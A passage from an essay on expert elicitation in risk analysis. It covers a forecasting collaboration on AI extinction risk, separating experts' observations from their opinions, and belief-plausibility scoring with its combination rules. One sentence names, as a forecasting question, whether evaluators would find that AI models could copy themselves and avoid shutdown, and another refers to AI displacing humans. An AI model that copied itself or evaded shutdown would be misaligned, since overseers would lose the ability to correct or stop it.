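The groups hardly converged, and many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments. But the collaboration narrowed down the possible reasons for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the cause. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Judging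 by how much participants expected to change their forecasts, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups disagreed more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. They gave similar probabilities to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

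They also disagreed about method. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. On an online forum that carried a summary of the study, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because precedent favours the other side. Another agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He counted it against these arguments that they had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records, and suspected that people who work on AI safety have a stake in believing them. His point about persuasion has some force, but those records came mostly from short-term questions, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than specialists did in the institute's 2022 tournament.

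For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Relying on peers this way is reasonable if they would be responding to good evidence, but it also means that similar forecasts from eleven people are far from eleven independent opinions.

Developers of rival risk analysis methods could run a collaboration of this kind more easily than forecasters of extinction by 2100, who can't settle their main question this century. Advocates of event trees and STPA, for example, could agree beforehand on which result of a benchmark exercise would change their minds, and get the result within months.

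### Recording observations separately from conclusions

Some developers of medical guidelines separate expert evidence, which is what a clinician has observed, from expert opinion, which is what the clinician concludes from it. For example, "I gave this drug to thirty patients and four had a bad reaction" is evidence, while "This drug is too dangerous" is an opinion, and another doctor could reach a different one from the same patients. Stan Kaplan proposed something similar for risk analysis in 1992, which he called "Expert Information". In *Letter to the Editor, Combining Probability Distributions from Experts in Risk Analysis* (2000), he admitted that his original paper had not explained it clearly.

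A regulator could ask each panellist how many event trees they have worked on, and how many of those trees left out the way a later incident began. Suppose four engineers report a total of 45 trees and 10 such misses. The organiser compares dates and clients, finds that 15 of the trees and 4 of the misses are duplicates, and counts 6 misses in 30 trees. The miss rate barely changes, from 22% to 20%, but the regulator now knows that it has a third less evidence than it first appeared. The organiser could not have removed this overlap if the engineers had only given their opinions that event trees are "fairly reliable".

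Observations have weaknesses too, because people forget failures and can't count a missed hazard until it causes an incident. Rae and Alexander also found no evidence that collecting experts' intermediate reasoning and combining it by formula makes forecasts more accurate. The argument for collecting this reasoning is that it exposes double counting and lets other people draw their own conclusions.

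### Recording ignorance

An expert who says there is a 50% chance that event trees are the better method may have seen strong evidence on both sides, or hardly any evidence at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking for enough information to tell these apart. As in the evidential reasoning that Tonn and Stiefel assessed, she can leave part of her certainty uncommitted. If $C$ is her certainty in the claim, $N$ her certainty in its opposite and $I$ the uncommitted rest, then

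$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I.$$

Lohn explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. If you go by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

If experts scored methods this way, a veteran who has often seen event trees succeed and fail might answer $[0.45, 0.45, 0.10]$, while an AI researcher who has never used one might answer $[0.05, 0.05, 0.90]$. Both would say 50% if asked for a probability. From the scores, the regulator can tell that further testing could easily change the researcher's mind, but probably not the veteran's.

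Lohn also applies the idea to the collaboration on AI risk, where the two groups began with forecasts of about 0.001 and 0.25. Mathematically, both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much more certainty that it wouldn't happen and the concerned participants had much more ignorance. Nobody asked the participants about this, so we don't know whether it was the case, but Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

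Combining the scores raises the problem of dependence again, because the two main rules that Lohn describes assume independent experts. If twenty people each answer $[0.1, 0, 0.9]$, either rule gives a combined belief of $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, although no individual had more than slight evidence. If the twenty count as only three independent experts, a rough correction gives $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$. For experts who have read the same studies, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and would leave the twenty identical answers unchanged.

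The rules also treat conflict differently. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a claim and 85% certain of its opposite, and another is 20% and 80% certain. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and gives the claim a plausibility of 0.04. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance and gives 0.32. A regulator should therefore publish the individual scores and name the rule. Lohn concedes that the scores may be less accurate than probabilities, partly because analysts have had less practice with them, and recommends them mainly for making uncertainty clearer. A panel on methods would get most of that benefit by also asking how strong the evidence is that a method is better and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it isn't.
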